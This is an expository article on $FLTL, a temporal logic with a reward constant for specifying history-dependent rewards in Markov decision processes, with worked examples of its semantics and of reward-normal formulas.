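# Future-tense temporal logic with a reward constant ($FLTL) for rewards that depend on history

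## Why would a reward depend on history, and how can a formula describe it?

Future-tense linear temporal logic with a reward constant, or $FLTL, is a formal language for stating when a planning program should receive reward. It comes from decision-theoretic planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for good courses of action when actions have uncertain outcomes. Its formulas combine ordinary propositions ("the door is open") with operators for time ("at the next step", "until") and a symbol, $, that marks when reward arrives. Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney introduced it in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2002) for rewards that depend on what has happened so far, not just on the current state.

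Many ordinary tasks call for rewards that depend on history. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) describes a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) adds a care robot that is rewarded for seeing that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or for visiting all the rooms of a ward in a given order. A snapshot of the ward as the patient swallows a pill does not show whether it is the first pill in eight hours or the second, so a reward computed from the snapshot alone will be wrong in one of the two cases.

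### From Markov decision processes to rewards on histories

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a starting state s0 and, for each state, a set of available actions. The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ is Pr(s, a, s′), and a reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state. "Markov" means that neither the chance of the next state nor the reward depends on anything before the present. Some definitions differ slightly, such as the one in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025), where the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state.

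A policy π picks an action for each state. Its value at s0 is the expected total of the rewards it leads to, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s0) = E[ R(Γ0) + β·R(Γ1) + β²·R(Γ2) + … ]

Here Γ0, Γ1, Γ2 and so on are the states at successive stages, starting from Γ0 = s0, and the discount factor β is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 at stage 10 adds about 0.35. Because nothing before the present matters, the value of a state depends only on its own reward and on the values of the states that can follow it:

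V(s) = R(s) + β · Σ Pr(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′), summing over s′

Standard algorithms such as value iteration and policy iteration find the best policy by working on these equations, one for each state.

In a decision process with non-Markovian rewards, or NMRDP, as Bacchus and colleagues define it, the reward function takes a whole history, meaning the finite sequence of states from the start up to the present stage. If the process has passed through the history Γ(i) = ⟨Γ0, …, Γi⟩, the reward at stage i is R(Γ(i)). Actions still have Markovian effects. A policy may also depend on the past, so it maps histories to actions, and its value is the same discounted expectation with R(Γ(i)) in place of R(Γi). Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Do It for HER*, which applies it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. Their histories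 record actions as well as states.

### Two states and one remembered bit

A small example comes from Thiébaux and colleagues (2006). A process has two states: s0, where the proposition p is false, and s1, where p is true. It starts in s0, where the agent can choose between actions a and b. Action a leads to s1 with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.5; otherwise, the process stays in s0. In s1, the agent can stay (action c) or go back to s0 (action d), and both actions always succeed. The agent receives a reward only the first time p is true.

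Suppose the reward is 1 and β is 0.9. An agent that always chooses b in s0 first reaches s1 at stage n with probability 0.5ⁿ, and a reward at stage n is discounted to 0.9ⁿ. The value of this policy at s0 is therefore 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + … = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. Always choosing a gives 0.09/0.19, or about 0.474. So b is the better action until p first becomes true, and after that the agent's choice of action makes no difference.

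No reward on the states s0 and s1 alone can reproduce this. The histories ⟨s0, s1⟩ and ⟨s0, s1, s0, s1⟩ both end in s1, but the reward is 1 at the end of the first and 0 at the end of the second, so R(s1) would have to be both 1 and 0. Letting the reward also depend on the action and the next state does not help, because if the agent chooses b each time it is in s0, both histories end with the same step, from s0 to s1 by b.

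Setting R(s1) = 1 would describe a different task, in which the agent is rewarded for every stage it spends in s1. The mistake is harmless in this small process, but suppose each stage spent in s0 brought an extra 0.5. An agent that has already collected its 1 should then return to s0, because the intended rule gives no further reward in s1, but the simplified rule makes staying in s1 for ever the best policy.

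One extra bit solves this problem by recording whether p was true at some earlier stage. Pairing each state with the bit gives four expanded states.

| State | Was p true earlier? | Reward | Where the actions lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | no | 0 | a or b: to s1/no with probability 0.1 or 0.5, else no change |
| s1 | no | 1 | c: to s1/yes; d: to s0/yes |
| s0 | yes | 0 | a or b: to s1/yes with probability 0.1 or 0.5, else no change |
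| s1 | yes | 0 | c: no change; d: to s0/yes |

The bit must record whether p was true before the present stage. A bit for "p has been true by now" would be "yes" on every visit to s1, including the first, so it could not distinguish the first visit from later ones.

On the expanded states the reward is Markovian again, so the ordinary equations apply. Let v be the value of s0/no under "always b". The state s1/no has value 1 because no reward can follow it, so the infinite sum over histories reduces to one equation, v = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v), which gives 0.818 as before.

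Bacchus and colleagues worked out when such a replacement is faithful. In the 2006 paper's slightly adapted version of their conditions, each expanded state belongs to one original state and offers the same actions. Whenever the original process can move from s to s′, every expanded version of s has exactly one successor that belongs to s′, reached with the same probability. Along every possible run, the reward attached to the expanded state equals the reward the original process gives to the history. The runs of the two processes then match one to one, so an optimal policy for the expanded MDP is also optimal for the NMRDP, with the same value. To follow it, an agent only has to update the bit as it observes each state. Adalat and Belardinelli prove a similar result for reward monitors, machines that read the states one at a time and output a reward for each. Once the agent's state includes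 the monitor's state, a policy that ignores the rest of the past is good enough.

Researchers still build such expansions by hand. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) rewards a robot for reaching new regions. Its proof that this reward is non-Markovian relies on the same fact as the two-state process, that a second visit to a region earns nothing. Adding a record of progress to the state makes the reward Markovian.

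When a reward depends on a single goal, it is easy to see that one bit of memory is enough. In general it is harder to see what to remember, and remembering too much adds states, which can greatly slow standard MDP algorithms. Storing the entire history always works in principle, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of stages, and a reward for "the first time p is true" needs only one bit. Other rewards need a long memory. Bacchus and colleagues point out that if the reward depends on whether p was true exactly n steps ago, the process has to keep track of p over the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possible patterns. For n = 10, that is 1,024 versions of a single original state.

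### Describing a set of histories

The alternative is to state which histories should bring reward and to leave the bookkeeping to an algorithm. In $FLTL's vocabulary a set of histories is a behaviour, and reward arrives at the end of each history in the set. For the two-state process the behaviour is

{ ⟨s0, s1⟩, ⟨s0, s0, s1⟩, ⟨s0, s0, s0, s1⟩, … }

This set is infinite, so nobody can write it out in full. Even a table that stops at some stage soon becomes impractical. By stage 10 the process has 1,024 possible histories, and only one of them, ten visits to s0 followed by s1, belongs to the behaviour.

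A formula can replace the list. An ordinary propositional formula picks out a set of states, as p picks out the states in which p is true. With operators for time, a formula can pick out a set of histories. Some of these operators look forward from the present stage and others look back. Suppose q means "someone asks for the door to be opened" and p means "the door is open". Someone asks only at stage 1, and the door is closed at stages 0, 1 and 2 and open from stage 3 onward.

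The future-tense operators in $FLTL are these:

- **Next**, written ○f, holds if f holds at the following stage. At stage 2, ○p is true, because the door is open at stage 3. At stage 1 it is false.
- **Weak until**, written f U g, holds if f holds from now on until g does, and for ever if g never does. At stage 0, ¬p U q is true: the door is closed at stage 0 and the request comes at stage 1. At stage 2 it is false, because no further request comes and the door does not stay closed. Had the door stayed closed for ever, the formula would have been true at stage 2 as well. The more common "strong" until would still be false there, since it requires g to happen at some point.
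- **Always**, written □f, holds if f holds now and at every later stage. It is shorthand for f U ⊥, where ⊥ is a formula that is never true. At stage 3, □p is true; at stage 2 it is false.

The past-tense operators belong to the logic PLTL, in which a formula is true or false at the end of a history:

- **Previously**, written ⊖f, holds if there was a stage before this one and f held at it. At stage 2, ⊖q is true. At stage 0 it is false, and so is ⊖¬q, because there is no earlier stage for either to be about.
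- **Since**, written f S g, holds if g held at some stage up to and including the present, and f has held at every stage after that one. At stage 2, ¬p S q is true: the request came at stage 1 and the door has been closed since. At stage 3 it is false, because the door is now open.

Small formulas like these can be combined into useful ones. The formula p ∧ ⊖(¬p S q) is true at stage 3, when the door opens in answer to the request, and false at stage 4, when the door is still open. For the two-state process, the formula p ∧ ¬⊖(⊤ S p) means "p is true for the first time" and replaces the infinite set of histories. Here ⊤ is always true, so ⊤ S p means "p has been true at some point". The formula is true at the end of ⟨s0, s0, s1⟩, because p is true now and the history up to the previous stage contains no s1. It is false at the end of ⟨s0, s1, s0, s1⟩, because s1 also occurred earlier.

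In the 1996 paper, a reward function is a finite list of such formulas, each with a number attached, and the reward for a history is the sum of the numbers whose formulas hold at its end. This allows graded rewards. For example, suppose the agent receives r1 if it reaches the goal one step after a command, r2 if it does so within two steps, and r3 if within three. An agent that takes one step then receives r1 + r2 + r3, while one that takes three steps receives only r3.

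Bacchus and colleagues chose the past tense because agents should earn rewards for what has already happened. Their algorithm automatically turned the formulas into expanded states, and they remarked in closing that forward-looking logics might work similarly. A year later, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) adapted the approach to solvers that never list the states individually, by adding variables that track the relevant facts about the past.

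The 2002 proposal was designed for planners that search forward from s0, construct states only as they reach them, and return the best policy found when time runs out. These planners often examine only a fraction of the process. The 1996 method, in its most compact form, does a great deal of work before such a search can begin, and the 1997 method produces too many expanded states for it. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore turned to future-tense formulas, which a program can rewrite state by state during the search, a technique they took from the planner TLPlan. A past-tense formula is evaluated at the end of a history, which fixes when the reward is given, but a future-tense formula has no such built-in moment. The constant $ marks it. Slaney (2005), in *Semipositive LTL with an Uninterpreted Past Operator*, describes $ as "true just at the end of some behaviour of interest".

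## What does a formula with a reward constant say?

The constant $ is true when reward arrives, so the truth of a formula containing $ depends on which histories bring reward. But the formula is meant to specify those histories. $FLTL avoids this circularity in two steps. The first step defines when the formula is true relative to a given behaviour B. In the second step, the formula is assumed to be true and B is the unknown.

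A $FLTL formula describes a set of finite histories, whereas an ordinary future-tense formula describes the infinite sequences of states in which it is true. Slaney notes that $FLTL formulas therefore express behaviours in a different sense from the standard one in temporal logic.

### The grammar

The smallest formulas are the literals: a proposition p, a negated proposition ¬p, ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false) and $. All other formulas are built from these and have the form f ∧ g ("and"), f ∨ g ("or"), ○f ("next") or f U g ("weak until"), where f and g are formulas.

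Negation can therefore stand only in front of an ordinary proposition, never in front of $. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues still write negations and arrows wherever the official grammar has an equivalent. For example, p → $ is short for ¬p ∨ $. But $ → p has no equivalent, because it would need ¬$. □p → $ has none either, because ¬□p means that p will be false at some point, and the language has no operator for "eventually".

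The abbreviation ○ᵏf means that f is true exactly k steps from now, ◇ₖf means that f is true at one or more of the next k stages, and □ₖf means that f is true at all of them. The next k stages don't include the present one. Since ◇₂f is ○f ∨ ○○f, the language can express "eventually" with a deadline, but not without one.

### Truth relative to a given behaviour

Let Γ be an infinite sequence of states. As before, Γi is the state at stage i and Γ(i) is the history up to that stage. Given a behaviour B, the following clauses define when a formula is true at stage i of Γ relative to B.

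| Formula | True at stage i of Γ, relative to B, exactly when |
|---|---|
| $ | the history Γ(i) is in B |
| ⊤ | always |
| ⊥ | never |
| p | p is true in the state Γi |
| ¬p | p is false in the state Γi |
| f ∧ g | f and g are both true at stage i |
| f ∨ g | f or g or both are true at stage i |
| ○f | f is true at stage i + 1 |
| f U g | for every k ≥ i: if g is false at all stages from i to k, then f is true at stage k |

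A formula is true of a whole sequence if it is true at stage 0. So p → $ concerns only the first state, and rewarding p at every stage where it holds requires the □ in □(p → $).

The clause for $ is the only one that mentions B. The others are the usual clauses for future-tense logic, so a formula without $ keeps its ordinary meaning. The clause for $ is also the only one that looks at the past. Whether p is true at stage i depends on the state Γi alone, but $ depends on the entire history Γ(i), so it can be true on one visit to a state and false on the next. Gretton, in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2014), describes $ as a past operator that takes no arguments. (Readers of that paper should know that it reserves the name $FLTL for a smaller fragment of the language.)

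The two-state process, in which p is false in s0 and true in s1, illustrates the first step. Suppose B contains only the histories that end with the first visit to s1. Then □(p → $) is false of the sequence that alternates s0, s1, s0, s1 forever, because at stage 3 p is true but the history ⟨s0, s1, s0, s1⟩ is not in B, so $ is false. If B instead contains every history that ends in s1, the formula is true of this sequence and of every other.

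### Solving for the behaviour

In the second step, the task is to find a B that makes the formula true. Say that a behaviour qualifies for f if f is true of every sequence of states relative to it. Thiébaux and colleagues define the behaviour that f represents as the intersection of all the qualifying behaviours:

B_f = ⋂ { B : f is true of every sequence relative to B }

A history belongs to B_f if every way of making f true includes a reward for that history. "Every sequence" includes sequences that the available actions could never produce, so the formula's meaning doesn't depend on the actions, and no history can qualify just because events happen to turn out conveniently.

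The intersection is needed because many behaviours qualify. For □(p → $), the set of all histories ending in s1 qualifies. So does that set with ⟨s0⟩ added, and so does the set of all histories, which would reward the agent at every stage. Adding histories to a qualifying behaviour always gives another qualifying behaviour. A larger B can only turn $ from false to true, and since $ never appears under a negation, this cannot make a true formula false, so a formula alone cannot rule out extra rewards.

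B_f is the intersection of all qualifying behaviours, so it excludes rewards that the formula allows but doesn't require. Thiébaux and colleagues call this semantics "stingy". They reason that □(p → $) requires a reward whenever p is true and gives no grounds for any other, even though a more generous allocation would be consistent with it. Except for some pathological formulas, such as $ ∨ ○$, which doesn't settle which of two stages should be rewarded, B_f is itself a qualifying behaviour and therefore the smallest one.

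### Why "not $" and "eventually" are missing

Under the stingy reading, a reward arrives only if the formula requires it, so the logic needs no way to express that a reward does not arrive. Thiébaux and colleagues say they deliberately left out both ¬$ and "eventually". A logic would need them for theorising about rewards, for instance to state that there will always be another reward eventually, but not for making sure that rewards arrive where they should. According to the paper, including them would also cause technical difficulties in relating formulas to behaviours.

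The paper does not spell out these difficulties, but examples are easy to construct. Suppose $FLTL allowed ¬$ and someone wrote □(p → $) ∧ □(q → ¬$) to reward p and withhold reward during q. In a state where p and q are both true, $ would have to be both true and false, so no behaviour would qualify. The intersection of no sets is by convention the set of everything, so the formula would reward every history, including those that end in q.

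"Eventually" fails for a different reason. Let ◇$ mean that a reward arrives at some point. Rewarding all histories longer than one state makes ◇$ true, and so does rewarding all histories longer than two states, or longer than a million. No history belongs to all of these sets, so their intersection is empty, but ◇$ is false when no history is rewarded. There is therefore no smallest set of rewarded histories that makes ◇$ true, because the reward can always come later. This cannot happen in $FLTL itself, because whenever a formula is false of a sequence, a finite stretch of the sequence is enough to show it.

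Weak until matters for a related reason. The formula ¬p U (p ∧ $) should reward the first time p is true. Strong until would also require p to become true eventually. No allocation of rewards can make that happen in a sequence where p stays false, so no behaviour would qualify and the formula would again reward everything.

### Limiting cases

B does not affect whether a formula without $ is true. If the formula is true of every sequence, as p ∨ ¬p is, every behaviour qualifies, including the empty one, so B_f is empty. Otherwise, no behaviour qualifies and B_f contains every history. The reward formula p therefore rewards the agent at all times. Thiébaux and colleagues called this case "a little artificial" in 2002 and considered it harmless, since a formula without $ does not describe rewards.

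The same thing can happen to formulas that do contain $, and there it is less harmless. Somebody who wants to reward p at the start might write p ∧ $. This formula requires p to be true at stage 0 of every sequence, which no behaviour can bring about, so B_f again contains every history. The right formula is p → $. Such mistakes can be caught by replacing $ with ⊤ and checking whether the result is true of every sequence. This works because adding histories to a behaviour that qualifies never disqualifies it. If any behaviour qualifies, then so does the set of all histories, and relative to that set $ is always true. For p ∧ $ the result is equivalent to p, which is not true of every sequence. For ¬p U (p ∧ $) it is ¬p U p, which is true of every sequence because U is weak until.

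Simple formulas that pass this test show how larger ones work. On its own, $ rewards exactly the histories that consist of one state, because it concerns only stage 0. Putting ○ in front of a formula delays its rewards by one stage, so ○$ rewards the histories of two states. The formula □$ rewards every history. Gretton notes that, in the fragment planners use in practice, a conjunction f ∧ g rewards every history that f or g rewards. This is because each half requires certain rewards, and a behaviour that satisfies both must provide them all.

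### Five formulas on one sequence

For the main examples, let p mean "the robot delivers coffee" and c mean "somebody asks for coffee". In this sequence of eight stages, the robot delivers coffee once before anybody has asked, and at stage 5 somebody asks as it delivers a cup.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (delivery) | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
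| c (request) | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |

For each formula f, we collect the histories that every qualifying behaviour must contain. If the set of just those histories also qualifies, it is B_f.

The formula □(p → $) is true of a sequence when $ is true at every stage with a delivery. If a sequence begins with a history that ends with a delivery, the formula is true of the sequence only if that history is in B. Every qualifying behaviour therefore contains all the histories that end with a delivery. The set of these histories also qualifies, because it makes $ true at every delivery. On the sample sequence, reward arrives at stages 1, 4, 5 and 7.

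The formula □(p → □$) requires reward at the stage of a delivery and at every later stage. Any history that contains a delivery must therefore be in B. The set of all such histories qualifies as B, because every continuation of a history with a delivery also contains that delivery. Reward arrives at stages 1 to 7. Although □$ refers to the future, the delivery that earns each reward has happened by the time the reward arrives.

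For ¬p U (p ∧ $), let m be the first stage with a delivery. Since ¬p is false at m, the clause for until requires p ∧ $ to be true at some stage from 0 to m. That stage must be m, because p is false at every earlier stage. So $ is true at m, and every history that ends with its first delivery has to be in B. The clause requires nothing after stage m, since p ∧ $ has already been true. If there is never a delivery, ¬p is always true and the formula holds without any reward. On the sample sequence, only stage 1 brings reward.

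This last formula describes the rewarded behaviour in the two-state process. B_f also contains the history ⟨s1⟩, in which p is true at the start, but this makes no practical difference because the process always starts in s0.

The formula $ U ¬p exchanges the roles. It requires $ at stage k whenever p has been true at every stage from 0 to k. So B_f contains the histories in which every state has a delivery, and the agent receives reward until the first stage without one. The sample sequence has no delivery at stage 0, so no reward is due at any stage. If there had been a delivery at stage 0, reward would arrive at stages 0 and 1 and then stop permanently, because every later history includes stage 2, which has no delivery. If the run of deliveries never ended, the rewards would never end either, since weak until does not require ¬p ever to become true.

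The response formula □(c → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $))) applies the formula for the first delivery from the stage after each request. B_f therefore contains the histories that end with a delivery and have a request at some earlier stage, with no delivery in between. The requests at stages 2 and 3 both lead to the delivery at stage 4, which brings a single reward because $ is either true or false at a stage. The delivery at stage 5 brings no reward because the earlier requests have already had their delivery and the request at stage 5 counts only from stage 6 onward. That request leads to a reward at stage 7.

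| Formula | Histories it rewards | Stages rewarded | Stages rewarded if there is also a delivery at stage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(p → $) | end with a delivery | 1, 4, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| □(p → □$) | contain a delivery | 1 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| ¬p U (p ∧ $) | end with their first delivery | 1 | 0 |
| $ U ¬p | have a delivery at every stage | none | 0, 1 |
| □(c → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $))) | end with the first delivery after a request | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |

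Thiébaux and colleagues give further patterns in both papers on $FLTL. The formula □(c → ○□(p → $)) rewards every delivery after the first request, which here means stages 4, 5 and 7. The formula □(c → □ₖ(p → $)) rewards only deliveries within k steps of a request, so with k = 1 it rewards only stage 4. The 2006 paper also has a formula for keeping p true until q happens, ¬q U ((¬p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (q ∧ $)). It gives a single reward, at the first stage where q is true, if p was true at every earlier stage.

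One of the patterns does not quite match its description. To reward p at most once every k steps, both papers use □((○ᵏ⁺¹p ∧ □ₖ¬p) → ○ᵏ⁺¹$), which rewards p if it was false at each of the k stages before. But the formula starts counting at stage 0, so the earliest stage it can reward is k + 1. With k = 2, it rewards a delivery at stage 4 but not one at stage 1, even though that was the first delivery and surely deserved a reward. Adding "∧ (¬p U (p ∧ $))" fixes this by also rewarding the first delivery, whenever it comes.

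### Attaching numbers

So far a formula says only when reward arrives. To say how much, Thiébaux and colleagues attach a number r to each formula f, as Bacchus and colleagues did in the past tense, and write the pair as (f : r). For a collection φ of such pairs, called a reward function specification, the reward is again a sum:

R_φ(Γ(i)) = the sum of r over all pairs (f : r) in φ for which Γ(i) is in B_f

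Each formula's behaviour is independent of the other formulas in the collection, so a reward from one formula does not make $ true in another.

The example in both papers is the specification

φ = { ¬p U (p ∧ $) : 5.2, □(q → □$) : 7.3 }

The agent receives 5.2 the first time p is true, and 7.3 at every stage from the first time q is true. Suppose q is first true at stage 2 and p at stage 4. The rewards from stage 0 to stage 5 are then 0, 0, 7.3, 7.3, 12.5 (5.2 + 7.3) and 7.3. If p is instead first true at stage 1, the rewards are 0, 5.2, and then 7.3 at every later stage. The agent can receive 12.5 at most once, and only if q is first true no later than p.

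Although the two rewards are similar in size, the formulas make their total values very different. With the discount factor β = 0.9, a single reward of 5.2 at stage 0 is worth 5.2, while a reward of 7.3 at every stage from stage 0 onward is worth 7.3/(1 − 0.9), or 73. An agent that can achieve only one of p and q will nearly always choose q. The formula for a single reward of 7.3 for reaching q is ¬q U (q ∧ $).

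A smaller example comes with NMRDPP, the planning program that Thiébaux and colleagues describe in 2006. A coin starts out showing tails, and the agent can flip it or tilt it. The agent receives 5 the first time the coin shows heads, and 1 whenever it shows heads, heads, tails in succession. The paper states both rewards in the past tense. In the future tense, with h for heads, they are

{ ¬h U (h ∧ $) : 5, □((h ∧ ○h ∧ ○○¬h) → ○○$) : 1 }

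If the coin shows tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, the rewards are 0, 5, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1.

Attaching a number to each of two formulas differs from attaching one number to their conjunction. If p and q are both true at some stage, the specification { □(p → $) : 1, □(q → $) : 1 } gives a reward of 2 there, while { □(p → $) ∧ □(q → $) : 1 } gives 1. A specification may also contain the same formula with the same number more than once, and the numbers then add up.

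Because of the adding, two specifications can look quite different and still give the same rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues compare { p → $ : 3, q → $ : 2 } with

{ (p ∧ q) → $ : 5, (p ∧ ¬q) → $ : 3, (¬p ∧ q) → $ : 2 }

Both specifications give a reward of 5 at the start if p and q are true, 3 if only p is true, and 2 if only q is true. However, no formula in one corresponds to a formula in the other, so a program checking whether two specifications agree may have to do arithmetic as well as logic.

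The longer version also shows how to avoid adding rewards. If p and q together should earn 10, more than the sum of their separate rewards, changing the 5 to a 10 is enough. Bacchus and colleagues had already remarked in 1996 that independent, additive rewards were "not restrictive".

The number can be negative, so penalties need no new notation. The pair □(p → $) : −2 penalises the agent by 2 at every stage where p is true. The definition of B_f does not depend on the number's sign, so the agent is penalised for a history only if the formula requires it.

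## Why do some formulas fail to settle when reward is due?

In every example so far, the events that earn a reward have already happened when the reward arrives, but the grammar does not enforce this. Thiébaux and colleagues call $FLTL "rather too expressive", because some of its formulas make a reward depend on what happens afterwards, and others leave open which of several behaviours to reward. The definition of B_f still produces a set of histories for these formulas, and a planner could compute rewards from that set as usual, but they would not be the rewards that the formulas seem to describe.

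### Paying now for what happens next

The standard example of a reward that depends on the future is ○p → $, written ○¬p ∨ $ in the official grammar. It seems to mean that a reward is due now if p will be true at the next stage.

For any state s, some sequence that starts with s has p true at stage 1, because the definition considers every sequence of states. The formula is true of that sequence only if $ is true at stage 0, so every qualifying behaviour contains the history ⟨s⟩. The set of all one-state histories itself qualifies, because relative to it $ is true at stage 0 of every sequence. So B_f is the set of all one-state histories.

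The plain formula $ represents the same set, so the condition ○p has no effect and the agent collects its reward at stage 0 even if p is false at stage 1.

No other choice of behaviour would capture the intended meaning. In the two-state process, where p is false in s0 and true in s1, the sequences ⟨s0, s1, …⟩ and ⟨s0, s0, …⟩ both begin with the history ⟨s0⟩. The formula is meant to give a reward at stage 0 of the first sequence and none on the second. But if the behaviour contains ⟨s0⟩, the agent receives an unearned reward on ⟨s0, s0, …⟩, and if it doesn't, the formula is false of ⟨s0, s1, …⟩.

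The mistake can produce a reward function that doesn't distinguish between policies. Suppose someone wants to reward the coffee robot one stage before each delivery and writes □(○p → $), where p again means "the robot delivers coffee". A delivery could follow any history, so B_f contains every history. In the eight-stage example, with deliveries at stages 1, 4, 5 and 7, the writer presumably wanted rewards at stages 0, 3, 4 and 6, but the robot gets one at all eight stages. If each reward is worth 1 and β is 0.9, every policy has the value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, including one that never makes coffee.

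Sometimes the error is only one extra reward, which makes it harder to spot. The formula $ U ○p has this problem if it is meant to reward the agent at every stage until p is about to become true. If p first becomes true at stage 5, then ○p is true at stage 4 and the last reward should come at stage 3. But the agent's history up to stage 4 is not enough to determine whether p will be true at stage 5. Had p stayed false, the formula would have required a reward at stage 4, so B_f also contains the history up to stage 4 and the agent is rewarded there.

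Thiébaux and colleagues call such formulas reward-unstable. In a reward-stable formula, whether a history must be rewarded for the formula to be true does not depend on how the sequence continues. Formally, f requires the history Γ(i) on the sequence Γ if Γ(i) belongs to every behaviour relative to which f is true of Γ. The formula f is reward-stable if, whenever several sequences begin with the same history, f requires that history on all of them or on none. For example, if p holds in s1 but not in s0, the formula ○p → $ is reward-unstable because it requires ⟨s0⟩ on ⟨s0, s1, …⟩ but not on ⟨s0, s0, …⟩, where it is true without any reward.

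The same vocabulary gives a useful description of B_f. As long as at least one behaviour qualifies, a history h is in B_f exactly when f requires h on at least one sequence. The proof is short:

- Suppose f requires h on some sequence. A qualifying behaviour makes f true of all sequences, including that one, so every qualifying behaviour contains h. Hence h is in B_f.
- Suppose f requires h on no sequence, and let B be the set of all histories except h. On a sequence that begins with h, some behaviour without h makes f true. B includes that behaviour, and extra histories never make a true formula false, so f is true relative to B as well. On any other sequence, leaving out h makes no difference, and f is true there because it is true relative to the set of all histories. So B qualifies without containing h, and h is not in B_f.

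A single continuation that would call for a reward, however unlikely, is therefore enough to put a history into B_f.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, describe the language more simply. At each step, the agent gets the reward if $ must be true now for the formula to hold at the start. They find $FLTL "a little less intuitive" than past-tense logic, and unstable formulas give some support to this view because they make the word "must" ambiguous. If one possible future that requires the reward is enough, as in the definition of B_f, then ○p → $ always gives a reward at stage 0. If every possible future has to require it, the formula never gives a reward, which matches the result of the algorithm that computes rewards as states arrive. If only the actual future counts, whether the reward is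 due at stage 0 is unknown until stage 1. For a reward-stable formula, all three tests give the same answer.

### Leaving the choice open

The formula □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $) is reward-stable but still fails to settle when reward is due. It requires a reward either at every stage where p is true or at every stage where p is false. Each half is a good reward formula on its own.

Let P be the set of histories that end with p true, and Q the set of histories that end with p false. The left half of the formula is true of every sequence relative to P, and the right half is true of every sequence relative to Q, so both P and Q qualify. They have no history in common, so B_f, the intersection of all qualifying behaviours, is empty. But the empty set does not qualify. On the sequence s0, s1, s0, s1, …, p is false at stage 0 and true at stage 1, and neither stage brings a reward, so both halves of the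 formula are false.

P cannot be reduced to a solution that is also contained in Q, because removing any history from P makes the formula false on some sequence. If we remove a history h and continue h with a state in which p is false, the left half is false on that sequence because h brings no reward, and the right half is false because P contains no history that ends with p false. The same argument works for Q with the roles of p and ¬p exchanged. There are also mixed solutions, such as the set of histories whose first and last states agree on p. This set satisfies the left half on sequences that start with p true and the right half on all others.

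The best policy depends on which of these behaviours determines the rewards. In the two-state process, the best policy under P is to choose b in s0, which gives the better chance of reaching s1, and then stay in s1. Under Q, the best policy is to choose a in s0 and return to s0 whenever the process reaches s1. Under B_f there is never any reward, so all policies are equally good.

The smaller formula $ ∨ ○$ has the same fault without mentioning any proposition. It requires a reward at stage 0 or stage 1. Rewarding all one-state histories satisfies it, and so does rewarding all two-state histories. The intersection of these two sets of histories is empty, and the formula is false with no reward at either stage. In a process with two states, there are four ways to satisfy it without unnecessary rewards, because for each starting state one can reward either the one-state history or both of its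 two-state extensions. The formula makes sense as a promise ("I'll pay you today or tomorrow"), but it doesn't determine which day the payment comes.

Thiébaux and colleagues call a formula reward-determinate if there is a unique smallest behaviour among those that make it true. Otherwise the formula is reward-indeterminate, and B_f is usually too small to make it true, as in the two examples above. The exceptions are formulas such as p ∧ $, which are reward-indeterminate because no behaviour makes them true.

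Every failure that some behaviour could still satisfy involves an "or", but an "or" causes no trouble when the current state shows whether the reward is needed. For example, □(p → $) requires ¬p ∨ $ at every stage, and the state at that stage shows whether p holds. With ○¬p ∨ $, this information comes one stage too late. With $ ∨ ○$, no state ever determines which half should hold. The operator U can introduce the same problem, because f U g is equivalent to g ∨ (f ∧ ○(f U g)). In $ U ○p, whether rewards can stop depends on ○p, which becomes known one stage late.

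### The definition of reward-normality

A formula that is both reward-stable and reward-determinate is called reward-normal, and Thiébaux and colleagues stipulate that only such formulas should represent behaviours. They state the requirement as a single condition:

**f is reward-normal if and only if, for every sequence Γ and every behaviour B, f is true of Γ relative to B exactly when every history of Γ that is in B_f is also in B.**

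The 2002 version by Thiébaux and colleagues expresses the same condition as B_f ∩ pre(Γ) ⊆ B, where pre(Γ) is the set of all histories of Γ. A reward-normal formula thus requires only a reward at the end of every history in B_f. It puts no condition on the world and leaves no choice about the rewards. Both papers informally call this "no funny business".

"Exactly when" combines two claims, and each of them rules out one kind of failure.

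- **Enough:** if B contains all the histories of Γ that are in B_f, then f is true of Γ relative to B.
- **Needed:** if f is true of Γ relative to B, then B contains all the histories of Γ that are in B_f.

The "enough" claim makes the formula reward-determinate. When B is B_f, it implies that f is true of every sequence relative to B_f, so B_f qualifies. B_f is the intersection of all qualifying behaviours, so it is contained in each of them and is the unique smallest one.

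The "needed" condition makes f reward-stable, because whether f requires a history h depends only on h and not on how the sequence continues. If h is in B_f, any behaviour that makes f true on a sequence beginning with h must contain h, so f requires h on all such sequences. If h is not in B_f, f requires h on none of them, because f is true of all of them relative to B_f, which does not contain h.

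Stability and determinacy together also imply the single condition. Suppose f has both properties. To show that the histories of Γ in B_f are needed, suppose f is true of Γ relative to B, and let h be one of these histories. By the description of B_f given earlier, f requires h on some sequence. By stability, f also requires h on Γ, so B contains h. To show that these histories are enough, suppose B contains all of them. By determinacy, f is true of Γ relative to B_f. Replacing B_f with B removes no reward along Γ and can only add some, which cannot make f false, so f is also true of Γ relative to B.

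Thiébaux and colleagues credit this theory to Slaney and say that Slaney's article examines stability and determinacy in depth. They also cite the article for the result that normality is decidable, so a program can in principle test any formula before use.

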